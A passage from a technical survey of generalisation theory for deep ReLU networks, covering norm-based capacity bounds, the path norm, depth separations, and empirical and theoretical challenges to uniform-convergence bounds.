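The bounds are much looser for layers of high rank. An example is a deep linear network with 50 inputs whose layers are 50 × 50 identity matrices, followed by a weight vector of length 1. All its spectral norms are 1, and the linear class with weight limit 1 has a complexity of at most X/√m. At depth 10, the spectral cover gives about 1,370 times this value, ignoring logarithms, and peeling in a logarithm gives about 200 million times. At depth 100, the factors are 49,000 and 10⁸⁵. The proofs account for only part of this gap. A limit on Frobenius norms that allows the identity layers also allows rank-one layers that each stretch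 a vector by a factor of 7.1, and the bound has to hold for those too.

### When a norm bound is smaller than counting

In the rounding cover, the amount by which each layer can magnify errors enters through a logarithm, as extra bits per weight. A norm bound avoids the factor of the number of parameters, but it is multiplied by each layer's magnification, so large norms increase it much more.

For the network of depth 100 and width 100 with a million parameters, the rounding cover needs about 669 bits per parameter at ε = 0.1. The square root of the total entropy, in nats, is about 21,500, so the bound on the gap is of order 21,500/√m. If the inputs have length 1 and the loss changes no faster than the output, peeling inside a logarithm gives a bound of 12.8R/√m, where R bounds the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. This is smaller only if R is below about 1,700, so the geometric mean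 of the 100 norms must be below 1.08. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a bounded product of norms is quite restrictive in practice.

Weight decay, which penalises the sum of all squared weights, limits the product of the layer norms only indirectly. Since ρ(ct) = cρ(t), we can rescale a network's layers to have equal norms without changing its output, so a total of μ² allows a product of up to (μ/√L)^L. For μ² = 400, this is 10⁸ at depth 10, 10³⁰ at depth 100 and 1 at depth 400. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that an exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable when only the total is limited, which is right as long as the average norm per layer stays well above 1.

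### Lower bounds

The linear class also gives lower bounds for networks with ReLU. A network with one unit per layer can compute Rρ(w·x) and −Rρ(w·x) for every w of length 1. Because t = ρ(t) − ρ(−t), the match between a linear function and the random signs is at most twice the best match among these functions. The deep class therefore has at least half the complexity of the linear class with weight limit R. If all inputs have length X, then for every depth L of at least 2

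0.35 RX/√m ≤ Rad_S(F) ≤ (1 + 1.18√L) RX/√m.

At depth 100 the two sides differ by a factor of 36.

Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, apply the same identity to networks with a limit on the sums of absolute weights. Two hidden units compute ρ(x_j) and ρ(−x_j), and the output weights R₁/2 and −R₁/2 combine them into (R₁/2)x_j. The class contains this linear function for every coordinate j, at every depth with at least one hidden layer. The complexity of the class is therefore at least 0.35 R₁/√m times the largest root-mean-square size of any input coordinate. The upper bound depends on R₁ and m in the same way, with an extra factor of order √(L + ln d).

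Bartlett and colleagues also use a comparison with linear functions to prove a lower bound of order ΛX/√m for networks whose product of spectral norms is bounded. (Their printed formula omits a division by the sample size.) This lower bound does not contain the sum over layers from their upper bound, so it cannot show that the factor L^(3/2) is necessary.

However, capacity does grow exponentially with depth at norm 2. Neyshabur and colleagues construct networks that can produce any labelling of the m = 2^D points in D dimensions whose coordinates are all ±1. The first layer has one unit per point, which outputs 1 at that point and 0 at the others, and the second layer sums the units for the points labelled 1. In this version, counting the bias as a weight, the two layers have Frobenius norms of at most D√m and √m, so R = Dm is enough. Any further layers can each have one unit that passes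 the output on unchanged.

Ten layers of norm 2 allow R = 1,024, which is enough to label 128 points in seven dimensions arbitrarily. A hundred such layers are enough to do the same for about 10²⁸ points in 93 dimensions. Any bound that holds for the entire class must therefore depend on the product of norms.

Complexity can also grow with width even when the spectral norms stay fixed. Golowich and colleagues consider W inputs and m examples, each with a single nonzero coordinate equal to X, spread evenly over the coordinates. The first layer multiplies each coordinate by s or −s, so its spectral norm is s, and the activation returns the largest result. For each coordinate, the network can output sX or 0 on its m/W examples, whichever matches their random signs better. This gains about 0.4 sX√(m/W) per coordinate. Summing over the W coordinates and dividing by m gives a complexity of about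 0.4 sX√(W/m). ReLU does not take a maximum over units, so for depths above 1 the result rules out width-free bounds based only on spectral norms for activations in general, but not for ReLU in particular.

None of these lower bounds contains a separate factor of √L. The depth-free bound also shows that, for fixed R and sample size, this factor cannot keep growing with L. Networks whose spectral norms multiply to less than R/m^(1/4) have outputs below RX/m^(1/4), and for all the others ln(R/Γ) is at most (ln m)/4. These results leave open whether some norm-bounded ReLU class needs the factor √L at moderate depths.

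## The path norm, and why depth then adds little

A bound that multiplies the norms of all the layers is large whenever every layer has some large weights, even if no route through the network uses more than one of them. The path norm avoids this by summing, over all routes from an input to the output, the absolute value of the product of the weights along each route. Neyshabur and colleagues introduced it as a penalty to add to the training error. Barron and Klusowski (2019), in *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, call it the total variation of the path weights.

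### A network with four routes

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units, one output and no biases. One hidden unit has incoming weights 1 and −2 and outgoing weight 2. The other has incoming weights 3 and ½ and outgoing weight −1. The products of the absolute weights along the four paths from input to output are 2, 4, 3 and ½, and the path norm is their sum, 9.5.

Multiplying the incoming weights 1 and −2 by ten and dividing the outgoing weight 2 by ten leaves the function unchanged, because ρ(10t) = 10ρ(t). The path norm also stays at 9.5, because every path through the unit contains exactly one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the two factors cancel. But the product of the layers' Frobenius norms rises from 8.4 to 23, and the sum of squared weights rises from 19 to 510.

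We can also rescale both units so that the absolute values of their incoming weights sum to 1. The outgoing weights become 6 and −3.5, and their absolute values sum to the path norm, 9.5. Barron and Klusowski prove that any ReLU network can be rescaled into this form. Rescaling unit by unit from the input side moves the entire size of the weights into one number, the path norm V.

If we replace every weight with its absolute value and set every input to 1, the network's output is the path norm V. We can therefore compute V without listing the routes, of which there are about 2 × 10³³ in a network of depth 20 and width 50 with 10 inputs.

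### Classes built one layer at a time

Nakhleh and Nowak turn this normal form into a definition. Let F₁ be the linear functions w·x + b with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and |b| ≤ 1. For L ≥ 2, F_L contains all the sums

v₁ρ(f₁) + … + v_Kρ(f_K), with f₁, …, f_K in F_{L−1} and |v₁| + … + |v_K| ≤ 1,

and the limits of such sums. The number of terms K can be as large as we like, so the width is unlimited. A depth-L network belongs to F_L if its path norm is at most 1, where each first-layer unit now counts once, by the larger of ‖w‖ and |b|. The norm of a function f at depth L is the smallest c for which f/c lies in F_L.

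Nakhleh and Nowak bound the Rademacher complexity of F_L by a constant times √((L + ln d)/m), where d is the number of inputs. The proof peels off layers inside a logarithm, as in the layer-norm bounds. Barron and Klusowski give explicit constants. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, counting the constant input for biases as one of the d, networks of path norm at most V satisfy

Rad_S(F) ≤ V √( 2(L ln 2 + ln(2d)) / m ).

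The bound for a linear model whose absolute weights sum to V is the same, except that it lacks the term L ln 2. With 100,000 inputs, the network bound is 1.25 times the linear bound at depth 10 and 2.6 times at depth 100.

The path norm helps most where the layers have high rank. In the earlier network of 50 × 50 identity layers followed by a weight vector of length 1, only one route leads from each input to the output, so the path norm is at most √50 ≈ 7.1 at any depth. For inputs of length at most X, the bound is at most 34X/√m at depth 10 and 86X/√m at depth 100. With the product of Frobenius norms, the constants were about 200 million and 10⁸⁵ instead of 34 and 86.

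### The entropy bound and its gap

For the average absolute or root-mean-square difference under any distribution of inputs, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that

ln N(ε, F_L) ≤ C (L + ln d) / ε².

With 10 inputs, going from depth 10 to depth 20 raises this bound by a factor of about 1.8, while the rounding cover for networks of width 50 grew by a factor of 4.2.

Barron and Klusowski had already proved the root-mean-square case, with a factor V² for networks of path norm V. Their earlier paper, *Approximation and Estimation for High-Dimensional Deep Learning Networks* (2018), used a sampling argument and a related but larger norm, and its bound has L³ where the later bound has L.

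The 2019 proof derives the entropy bound from a learning guarantee, the reverse of the usual order. Suppose a class contains many functions that are pairwise more than ε apart, and some method can recover any of them from m noisy observations with an error well below ε/2. The observations must then contain enough information to identify the function, which is about the logarithm of the number of functions. The information in m observations is at most m·r/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and r is the average squared error of predicting each observation from the earlier ones. For networks of path norm V and large noise, r is of order σV√((L + ln d)/m). The smallest m that allows recovery gives the entropy bound.

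The known lower bound comes from shallow networks. Because ρ(ρ(t)) = ρ(t), an extra layer can pass on each unit's output unchanged, so F₂ ⊂ F₃ ⊂ F₄ and so on. Every deeper class therefore contains F₂, whose entropy is at least of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)) when the distance between functions is their root-mean-square difference over the input region.

For 100 inputs the exponent in the lower bound is 1.94, close to the 2 in the upper bound. For 10 inputs it is 1.54, and at ε = 0.01 the lower bound is about 1,200 and the upper bound about 10,000, ignoring constants and the factor L + ln d. The lower bound does not contain L, so it can't show that the entropy grows with depth.

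To improve it, one would have to know which functions the additional layers contribute, and few examples are known. One is the pyramid

ρ( a − |x₁ − c₁| − … − |x_d − c_d| ),

which a network of depth 3 computes by building each absolute value from two units. With two or more inputs, no multiple of F₂ contains it, even with unlimited width. Nobody knows whether a fourth layer adds anything that three layers lack. Nakhleh and Nowak show that F_{L+1} equals F_L exactly when applying ρ to a function in F_L never leads out of F_L, and that once two successive classes are equal, all later ones are equal too.

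### One input

For functions of a single input between −1 and 1, Nakhleh and Nowak settle the question up to a factor of 2. At every depth L ≥ 2,

F₂ ⊂ F_L ⊂ 2F₂,

so every function a deep network can compute with path norm 1 is also within reach of a network with one hidden layer and path norm 2.

The proof is short for functions made of straight pieces. The total bend of f is the sum of the absolute changes in its slope. A hidden unit vρ(wx + b) with |w| ≤ 1 changes the slope by at most |v|, so the total bend is at most the shallow norm. The shallow norm can be larger because the network must also produce the first straight piece. If that piece lies on the line ax + b, two units that are active over the whole interval can produce it, adding max{|a|, |b|} to the norm. We call this quantity the size of the line.

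Composition with ReLU can increase the total bend, because cutting off the negative part of a function creates new kinks. To control this, Nakhleh and Nowak use the quantity

I(f) = size of the first line + size of the last line + total bend,

which ρ cannot increase. Suppose f dips below zero in the middle of the interval, going in with slope −s₁ and coming out with slope s₂. Its slope must change by at least s₁ + s₂ on the way. After ρ flattens the dip, there is a kink of size s₁ at one end and one of size s₂ at the other, so the total is no larger. If instead f starts out negative with slope a and first crosses zero with slope s, its first line and its bends up to the crossing contribute at least |a| + |s − a| ≥ s to I(f). Afterwards the first line is zero and a single kink of size s remains. The same argument works at the right end, which is why I(f) has to include the last line.

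A straight line in F₁ has I ≤ 2, because its size counts at both ends. If the absolute weights in a weighted sum add up to at most 1, the sum's I is at most the largest I among its terms, and the same holds for limits of such sums. So I(f) ≤ 2 at every depth. The shallow norm is never larger than I(f), and is therefore also at most 2.

The factor 2 is the best possible. The function 0.1ρ(x + ½) − 0.9ρ(x − ½) is in F₂. It rises to 0.1, then falls and crosses zero at 0.625. Cutting off the negative part leaves kinks of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, so the total bend is 1.8 and the result lies outside F₂. With weights 0.01 and 0.99, the total bend is 1.98. A third layer therefore enlarges the class slightly, and Nakhleh and Nowak conjecture that for one input no later layer enlarges it further.

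This also shows that the general Rademacher bound is loose for one-dimensional inputs, because it grows like √L while the true complexity is at most twice that of the shallow class. The best possible prediction error for targets in these classes is of order m^(−4/5) at every depth, as for shallow networks.

With several inputs that fill the unit ball, a function in F_L has a total bend of at most 2 along any line through the centre. A cosine wave with ten periods between −1 and 1 and a height of 0.008 has a total bend of 10, so any function that equals this wave along such a line has norm at least 5 at every depth.

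### The sawtooth

This seems to conflict with Telgarsky's standard example of the power of depth. Let T be the triangle that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two units are enough to compute T for inputs up to 1, since T(x) = 2ρ(x) − 4ρ(x − ½) there.

Applying T to its own output doubles the number of teeth, since the inner triangle passes over the whole interval twice. After k applications the function has 2^(k−1) teeth, 2^k − 1 kinks between 0 and 1, and slopes of ±2^k. (Nakhleh and Nowak print the number of teeth as 2^(L/2) for L applications, which would give a single triangle 1.4 teeth. The exponent should be L − 1.)

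Ten applications take ten hidden layers of two units each, for a depth of 11 and 61 parameters. The result has 1,023 kinks, and a network with one hidden layer needs at least one unit for each. Depth therefore reduces the number of units from at least 1,023 to 20, a saving like that of the zigzag networks with exponentially many linear pieces.

It saves almost nothing in path norm. At each of the 2^k − 1 kinks the slope changes by 2 × 2^k, and the norm at any depth is at least half the total bend, so it is at least

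(2^k − 1) 2^k.

For k = 10 this is 1,047,552. The obvious network with one hidden layer has a path norm of 2,096,128, so adding depth cannot reduce the path norm by much more than half.

Counting units favours depth here because the count does not depend on the size of the weights. Each application of T doubles the slopes, so ten applications produce slopes of 1,024. Without that amplification, the oscillation disappears. The triangle T/6 lies in F₂, and applying it ten times gives a single triangle of height 0.0000085, because after the first application, every input lies on the rising side of T.

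The path norm also does not depend on whether units are reused. In the deep sawtooth network, both units in each hidden layer feed both units in the next. If we give every unit its own copy of everything that feeds it, the network unfolds into a tree with 2,046 hidden units instead of 20. The tree has the same routes with the same products, so the path norm does not change. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that, for every function, some tree of this kind attains the smallest path norm. They consider this a weakness of the path norm, since people expect deep networks to work well partly because later units share the features that earlier ones compute.

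A small network with a large path norm is not necessarily hard to learn. For the 61-parameter architecture with weights up to 4, the rounding cover at ε = 0.1 takes about 2,900 bits, and 100,000 examples reduce the statistical term in the union bound to 0.1. With V at about a million, the path-norm bound needs about 10¹⁵ examples to do the same. The path norm is more useful when the network has far more parameters than examples, because the parameter count then gives no useful bound on the gap.

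### Sums of squares

Training usually penalises S, the sum of squared weights (weight decay). For a given S, the product of the layer norms can be at most (S/L)^(L/2), and Nakhleh and Nowak prove that the path norm cannot exceed this value either. A network with S ≤ L therefore belongs to F_L, and all the bounds above apply to it.

When S is larger than L, the path norm can be far larger than S, as the table shows for the sawtooth. The two-layer figures are lower bounds because a hidden unit with incoming weights of length a and outgoing weight v adds a² + v² ≥ 2a|v| to the sum of squares, and the products a|v| must add up to at least the total bend.

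| Applications of T | Kinks between 0 and 1 | Path norm, any depth (at least) | Sum of squares, deep network | Sum of squares, two layers (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 992 | 183 | 4,032 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1.0 million | 385 | 4.2 million |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1.1 trillion | 787 | 4.4 trillion |

If the sum of squared weights is the right measure of a network's size, depth keeps its advantage. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) shows that the advantage extends to learning from examples. The inputs are pairs of random unit vectors in d dimensions. The target multiplies their dot product by √d and applies a sawtooth with 3d cycles between −1 and 1. The learner may use any width and picks a network that trades off training error against the sum of squared weights.

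With two layers, the expected squared error stays above 0.0001 unless the number of examples is exponential in d, even if the learner makes the best possible trade-off. With three layers, on the order of d¹⁵/ε² examples are enough for error ε. For d = 10 and constant ε, that is on the order of 10¹⁵ examples, though Parkinson and colleagues expect fewer to be enough.

Approximating the target with two layers takes a sum of squared weights exponential in d, even at infinite width. Fitting m examples exactly takes a sum of only about m^((d+3)/(d−1)), which is little more than m when d is large. So unless m is exponential in d, the learner finds a network with a smaller sum that fits the examples but is far from the target elsewhere. Parkinson and colleagues also prove that whatever two layers can learn from polynomially many examples, three layers can too.

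Nakhleh and Nowak reply that separations like this depend on amplification that builds up across layers, which the sum of squares hides. This is true of the sawtooth at depth 11, but going from two layers to three still reduces the path norm exponentially, as it does the sum of squares. At depth 3, their inequality has the exponent 3/2. The three-layer networks in the proof have S/3 of order d^2.5, so their path norm is at most of order d^3.75, which is polynomial. At depth 2, the smallest possible S/2 is essentially the smallest possible path norm, so the exponential lower bound carries over. The exponential reduction is consistent with the limit on oscillation along lines, because 3d cycles require only a polynomial path norm.

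Both sides rely on oscillating targets. The slopes of the Parkinson targets grow without limit as d increases, and the paper describes a separation with bounded slopes as an unsolved problem.

The two costs also treat averages differently. The average of two functions in F_L is always in F_L. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, prove that this fails under weight decay for depths above 2 if the network has at least two inputs and two outputs. Deep linear networks show why. The smallest sum of squared weights that represents a matrix at depth L is L times the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. This minimum is L for a matrix that keeps only the first of two coordinates, and also L for one that keeps only the second. For their average it is 1.74L at depth 10, whereas the norm of an average never exceeds the larger of the two norms. Weight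 decay at large depth therefore favours functions that use few directions.

Training may limit one of these costs without any explicit penalty. Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, study two-layer networks whose hidden units each see small patches of the input. Gradient descent with step size η can settle only where the curvature of the training loss is at most about 2/η. At such a point, a weighted path norm is at most

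1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2 × training loss),

where R bounds the length of the inputs. With η = 0.01 and zero training loss, the limit is 99.5. The weight on each unit depends on how many patches activate it, so a unit that responds to very few of them can have large weights at almost no cost. Liang and colleagues construct data sets that a network can fit perfectly in this way.

For shallow networks, *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) bounds complexity by a path norm that measures how far the hidden weights have moved from their initial values. In its experiments, this norm is substantially smaller than the ordinary path norm.

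The path norm and the sum of squares are nearly equivalent at depth 2, so neither result shows which of the two is limited by training in deeper networks. Liang and colleagues leave the extension to deep networks for future work, because each layer's input there changes as the earlier layers train.

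## What the bounds predict for trained networks

At a fixed width and weight limit, almost every capacity bound for ReLU networks grows with depth. These bounds therefore allow a larger generalisation gap for deeper networks, but in many experiments the gap shrinks as depth increases.

### Deeper networks with smaller gaps

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) reports measured generalisation gaps and capacity figures for six residual networks (ResNets), which are convolutional networks with shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the next few layers. The networks share one design and have between 20 and 110 layers. Li and Xu trained them on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten categories.

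Li and Xu's VC figure is nL ln n, the upper bound on the VC-dimension without its constant. The last column of the table divides this figure by the 50,000 training images and takes the square root, which gives the order of the resulting bound on the generalisation gap.

| Depth L | Parameters n | Measured gap | VC figure | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 269,000 | 0.075 | 67 million | 37 |
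| 32 | 463,000 | 0.070 | 193 million | 62 |
| 44 | 657,000 | 0.063 | 387 million | 88 |
| 56 | 851,000 | 0.064 | 651 million | 114 |
| 74 | 1.14 million | 0.062 | 1.18 billion | 154 |
| 110 | 1.72 million | 0.058 | 2.72 billion | 233 |

The measured generalisation gap falls by 23% from depth 20 to depth 110, while the bound grows more than sixfold. The bound is vacuous at every depth because it exceeds 1, the largest value the gap can take. Lowering the bound to the measured gap of 0.058 at depth 110 would take about 820 billion training images.

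This conclusion does not depend on the missing constant, and depth is not its main cause. For 32-bit weights, the earlier limit of 32n bits gives a union bound of √(32n ln 2/(2m)), which has no unknown constant and no factor of L. It is 7.7 for the depth-20 network and 19.6 for the depth-110 network.

A vacuous bound is still true. It would be false if measured gaps exceeded it more often than its failure probability allows, and no gap can come near 37. Capacity theorems don't imply that a network with a larger bound will have a larger gap, and the measurements contradict that idea. The theorems limit the gap for the worst function in the class, which need not be the function that training returns.

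The experiment is also a limited test of depth. Each added layer brings more parameters, so depth L grows 5.5-fold while the parameter count n grows 6.4-fold, and the data can't separate their effects. Li and Xu used weight decay and trained on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images, and either could affect deep and shallow networks differently. Such copies are no longer independent draws from one distribution (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*), so the theorems don't strictly apply. The VC figure is calculated as if each ResNet were a fully connected network.

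Li and Xu list a single gap for each depth. With 10,000 test images, a test error of 6% has a standard error of about 0.002. The small rise between depths 44 and 56 is therefore within sampling noise, but the fall from 0.075 to 0.058 is too large for that.

In their other experiment, they trained networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The first two hidden layers have 2,048 units, and the other seven share a width that ranges from 64 to 4,096 across networks. The measured generalisation gap stays between 0.016 and 0.022 with no clear trend. The spectral-norm bound of Bartlett and colleagues, after division by the margin, ranges from 2.1 × 10¹⁵ to 1.5 × 10¹⁶.

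Even if we treat this figure as generously as a VC-dimension, dividing it by 60,000 and taking the square root, the bound on the gap is at least 180,000. These networks all have the same depth, so we can't use them to tell how depth affects the gap.

### Fitting random labels

In 2017 Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image networks on data with random labels. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) summarises their finding that deep networks used in practice can easily fit random data. The same networks generalise well when the labels are real.

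If an architecture can fit any labels on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, no VC bound can be useful for it at that sample size, however good the proof. A VC bound holds for every distribution, including one that gives each image a label chosen at random from the ten categories. On that distribution the trained network has a training error of 0 and a test error of 0.9, so the bound must be at least 0.9. The bound depends only on the function class and the sample size, so it is just as large when the labels are real.

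A norm bound can distinguish networks trained on real labels from those trained on random ones because it depends on the weights that training finds. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early deep image network, on CIFAR-10 with each kind of label. They used plain stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, without weight decay.

The product of the spectral norms closely tracked the gap between training and test error. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth. The raw margins were similar for real and random labels, but after division by the network's spectral complexity they were clearly smaller for the random labels. By this measure, CIFAR-100, which sorts the same kind of image into 100 categories, was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

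### An example where uniform convergence fails

One response to the random-label experiments is to bound a smaller class, leaving out the functions that fit random labels if training on real data never returns them. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) shows that this approach can fail even when the class contains only functions that training returns.

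They trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on m MNIST images, for different values of m, updating the weights after each image. Training stopped when the network classified 99% of the images with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell like m^(−0.43), but the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m, and the norm bounds grew at least like m^0.68. Ten times as much data thus divided the test error by 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by about 4.8 or more. The bounds scaled better with m when training used larger batches.

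Their main example is a linear classifier whose inputs have two parts. The first, x₁, has a few coordinates and equals 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second, x₂, is noise in D coordinates, where D is much larger than m. The noise is independent of the label, and each coordinate is normally distributed with variance 32/D, so the squared length of x₂ is about 32.

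Training starts with all weights at zero and adds y times the input for each example. The weights on x₁ end up as 2mu, and the weights on x₂ end up as the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

On a new input, the first part adds 2mu · 2yu = 4y to the output. The new noise is unrelated to the noise in the weights, so the second part adds a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 32√(m/D). If D = 1,024m, the standard deviation is 1. The classifier then makes a mistake only if this number is more than 4 in the wrong direction, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.

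The weights contain each training example's noise vector. On that example, the vector's inner product with itself contributes about 32y to an output of about 36y, so the training error is zero.

Reversing the sign of x₂ in every training example, while leaving x₁ and y unchanged, gives a mirrored sample S′. On each mirrored example the output is about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every one wrong. Yet S′ has the same distribution as S, because the noise is symmetric around zero.

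A uniform convergence bound must hold on all samples outside a single set whose total probability is at most δ. S and S′ each fall in that set with probability at most δ, so if δ is at most ¼, both fall outside it with probability at least ½.

The class must include the classifier trained on S, which has a true error of about 0.00003 and an error of 1 on S′, so the bound must be at least 0.9999. The actual generalisation gap is about 0.00003.

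A smaller class would not help, because the argument uses only classifiers that training returns, and nearly all of them have a tiny true error. Each classifier has its own bad sample, but under uniform convergence we can exclude only one set of samples for the whole class.

The norm bound for linear models has the same problem. The weight vector has length about 6√m, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is about 36, so twice the Rademacher bound divided by the margin is about 1.9 for any sample size.

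Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. Its inputs lie on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the label records which sphere. Moving every training point to the other sphere and switching its label gives a new sample with the same distribution. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000 of them, while its test error fell like m^(−0.5), where m is the number of training points.

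Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks behave similarly, with a decision boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions near the training points. Their result leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, which Li and Xu used. Neither example varies depth.

### Replies

The failure does not contradict the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if it has uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* notes that the example concerns one algorithm and one distribution, whereas learnability must hold for every distribution.

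Bartlett and Long (2020) object in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that the example shows a harmless kind of failure, in which a classifier with low test error has high error on the mirrored sample. Guaranteeing that a trained model has low test error only requires knowing that models with high test error rarely have low training error.

In the example that is trivially true, because every classifier in the class has a small true error, but we have to know this already. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not cover one-sided bounds, and add that existing techniques limit the error in both directions.

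Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a substitute Q for the trained model f̂. The gap splits into three parts:

err(f̂) − err_S(f̂) = [err(f̂) − err(Q)] + [err(Q) − err_S(Q)] + [err_S(Q) − err_S(f̂)].

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle part. A good substitute has nearly the same true error as f̂ but depends less on the particular sample, even if it fits the training data slightly worse.

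In one of their examples, the inputs are strings of bits. The learner mislabels a string only if the string is missing from the sample and its complement, with every bit flipped, is present. It makes no training errors and almost no errors on new strings. But it mislabels nearly every string in the flipped sample, which is as likely to be drawn as the original, so uniform convergence fails as before.

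The substitute redraws the first k bits of each training string at random and averages the results. This leaves the average true error unchanged and reduces the error on the flipped sample to about 2^(−k). For 1,000 strings of 40 bits and k = 20, the bound on the gap is about 0.007.

Linear regression with more parameters than examples can also be analysed by replacing the fitted model with a substitute, the model that the same procedure would fit to labels without noise. Under suitable conditions on the data, the class of substitutes has uniform convergence even though the class of fitted models doesn't. The substitute helps to explain a small generalisation gap, but it can't be used to calculate a bound from a trained model, because nobody can remove the noise from real labels.

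Bartlett and Long prove a limit on such calculations for linear regression that fits noisy data exactly with the shortest possible weight vector. Their result covers any bound that depends only on the fitted function, the sample size m and δ, holds for a broad family of distributions, and does not worsen quickly as data is added. For each such bound, they construct well-behaved distributions on which the fitted model's error exceeds the best possible error by at most a constant times 1/√m. Yet for most sample sizes, the bound exceeds a fixed constant on at least half of the samples.

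The proof compares two kinds of data. In one, the inputs come from a finite list whose length is a constant multiple of m, so test inputs often repeat training inputs. The model fits the label noise at inputs that appear once in the training set, so its predictions there are poor. In the other, inputs never repeat, and fitting the noise does almost no harm. Bartlett and Long match the two cases so that the fitted function has the same distribution in both. A bound computed from the function alone has to be large in the first case, so it is also large in the second.

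*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar limit for classification. If a class has VC-dimension v and the sample has at most v/2 examples, no formula that uses only the class, the sample and the learned function can estimate the true error to within about 1/8 for every algorithm and distribution. Any such formula fails for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution considered. With 50,000 images, the theorem applies to any class with a VC-dimension of at least 100,000.

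Gastpar and colleagues show that even a bound that depends on the algorithm cannot be tight on every distribution if the algorithm learns certain rich sets of functions well. They conclude that tight bounds require assumptions about the data or the algorithm. According to them, spectral-norm and path-norm bounds for large networks are among those their theorem shows cannot be uniformly tight, though they acknowledge that others disagree.

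### Ranking thousands of networks

A bound that is too large could still be useful if it ranked networks correctly. Jiang and colleagues tested how well about 40 complexity measures do this. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, without flipping or cropping the images. They used three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate, and stopped training each network at about the same training loss.

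They then compared networks that differed in only one setting. A score of 1 means the measure always ranked the networks in the same order as their gaps, −1 means it always ranked them in the opposite order, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

| Measure | Score when only depth changes | Average over seven settings |
|---|---|---|
| VC-dimension bound | −0.909 | −0.154 |
| Number of parameters | −0.909 | −0.154 |
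| Spectral-norm bound | −0.908 | −0.434 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | 0.526 | −0.341 |
| Path norm | 0.934 | 0.311 |

A score of −0.909 for the number of parameters means that the deeper network had the smaller gap in about 95% of comparisons. The path norm ranked the networks by gap almost perfectly, so it also usually fell as depth grew. A bound that multiplies the path norm by √L could therefore still shrink with depth in practice. But the path norm was less reliable when the other settings changed, and its score for the learning rate was only 0.049.

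A measure that predicts generalisation well on average can still fail completely in some cases. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, compared 24 measures on 1.6 million pairs of networks and discarded pairs whose generalisation gaps differed by no more than noise. For each measure, they found at least one change of settings where, with every random seed, it wrongly predicted whether the gap would grow or shrink.

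Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but some bounds based on Frobenius norms grew with the sample size, as Nagarajan and Kolter had observed for other norms. Width was hard to assess because it hardly affected the generalisation gap, and the noise filter left only 328 of 4,000 possible comparisons.

Dziugaite and colleagues' results for depth disagree with those of Jiang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, none of the 24 measures did much better than chance on average when only depth changed. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that most of the earlier networks used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and theirs did not. Their smaller CIFAR-10 networks also overfitted heavily. How well a measure predicts generalisation as depth changes can therefore depend on the size of the networks and how they were trained.

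Both studies used small networks by current standards, but later work has not removed the problem. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, and varied only the training algorithm and its learning rate. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the sample grew. With Adam at the same rate, it was near 0.1 and rose and fell irregularly. With Adam at 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as the sample grew. The test error was nearly the same in all three cases.

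In a second experiment, a growing share of the labels was replaced with random ones, which makes the task harder and increases the test error. Changing Adam's learning rate by a factor of ten reversed the direction in which the path norm moved.

Zhang and Louis also prove that this instability can occur when the function does not change. In some networks, such as those with certain forms of normalisation between layers, multiplying the weights by a positive number leaves the predictions unchanged. Training such a network with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay produces the same predictions at every step as a matched run with an exponentially growing learning rate and a different weight decay schedule. The weights in the matched run can become orders of magnitude larger, which increases any measure that depends on their size, while the test error is the same in both runs.

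## Measuring complexity at the trained network

A capacity bound gives one number for a whole class of functions, and the worst function in the class determines that number. Some researchers have instead proved bounds that give a separate number for each function, so a simple trained network can have a small bound even if the class also contains very complicated functions.

### A separate price for each function

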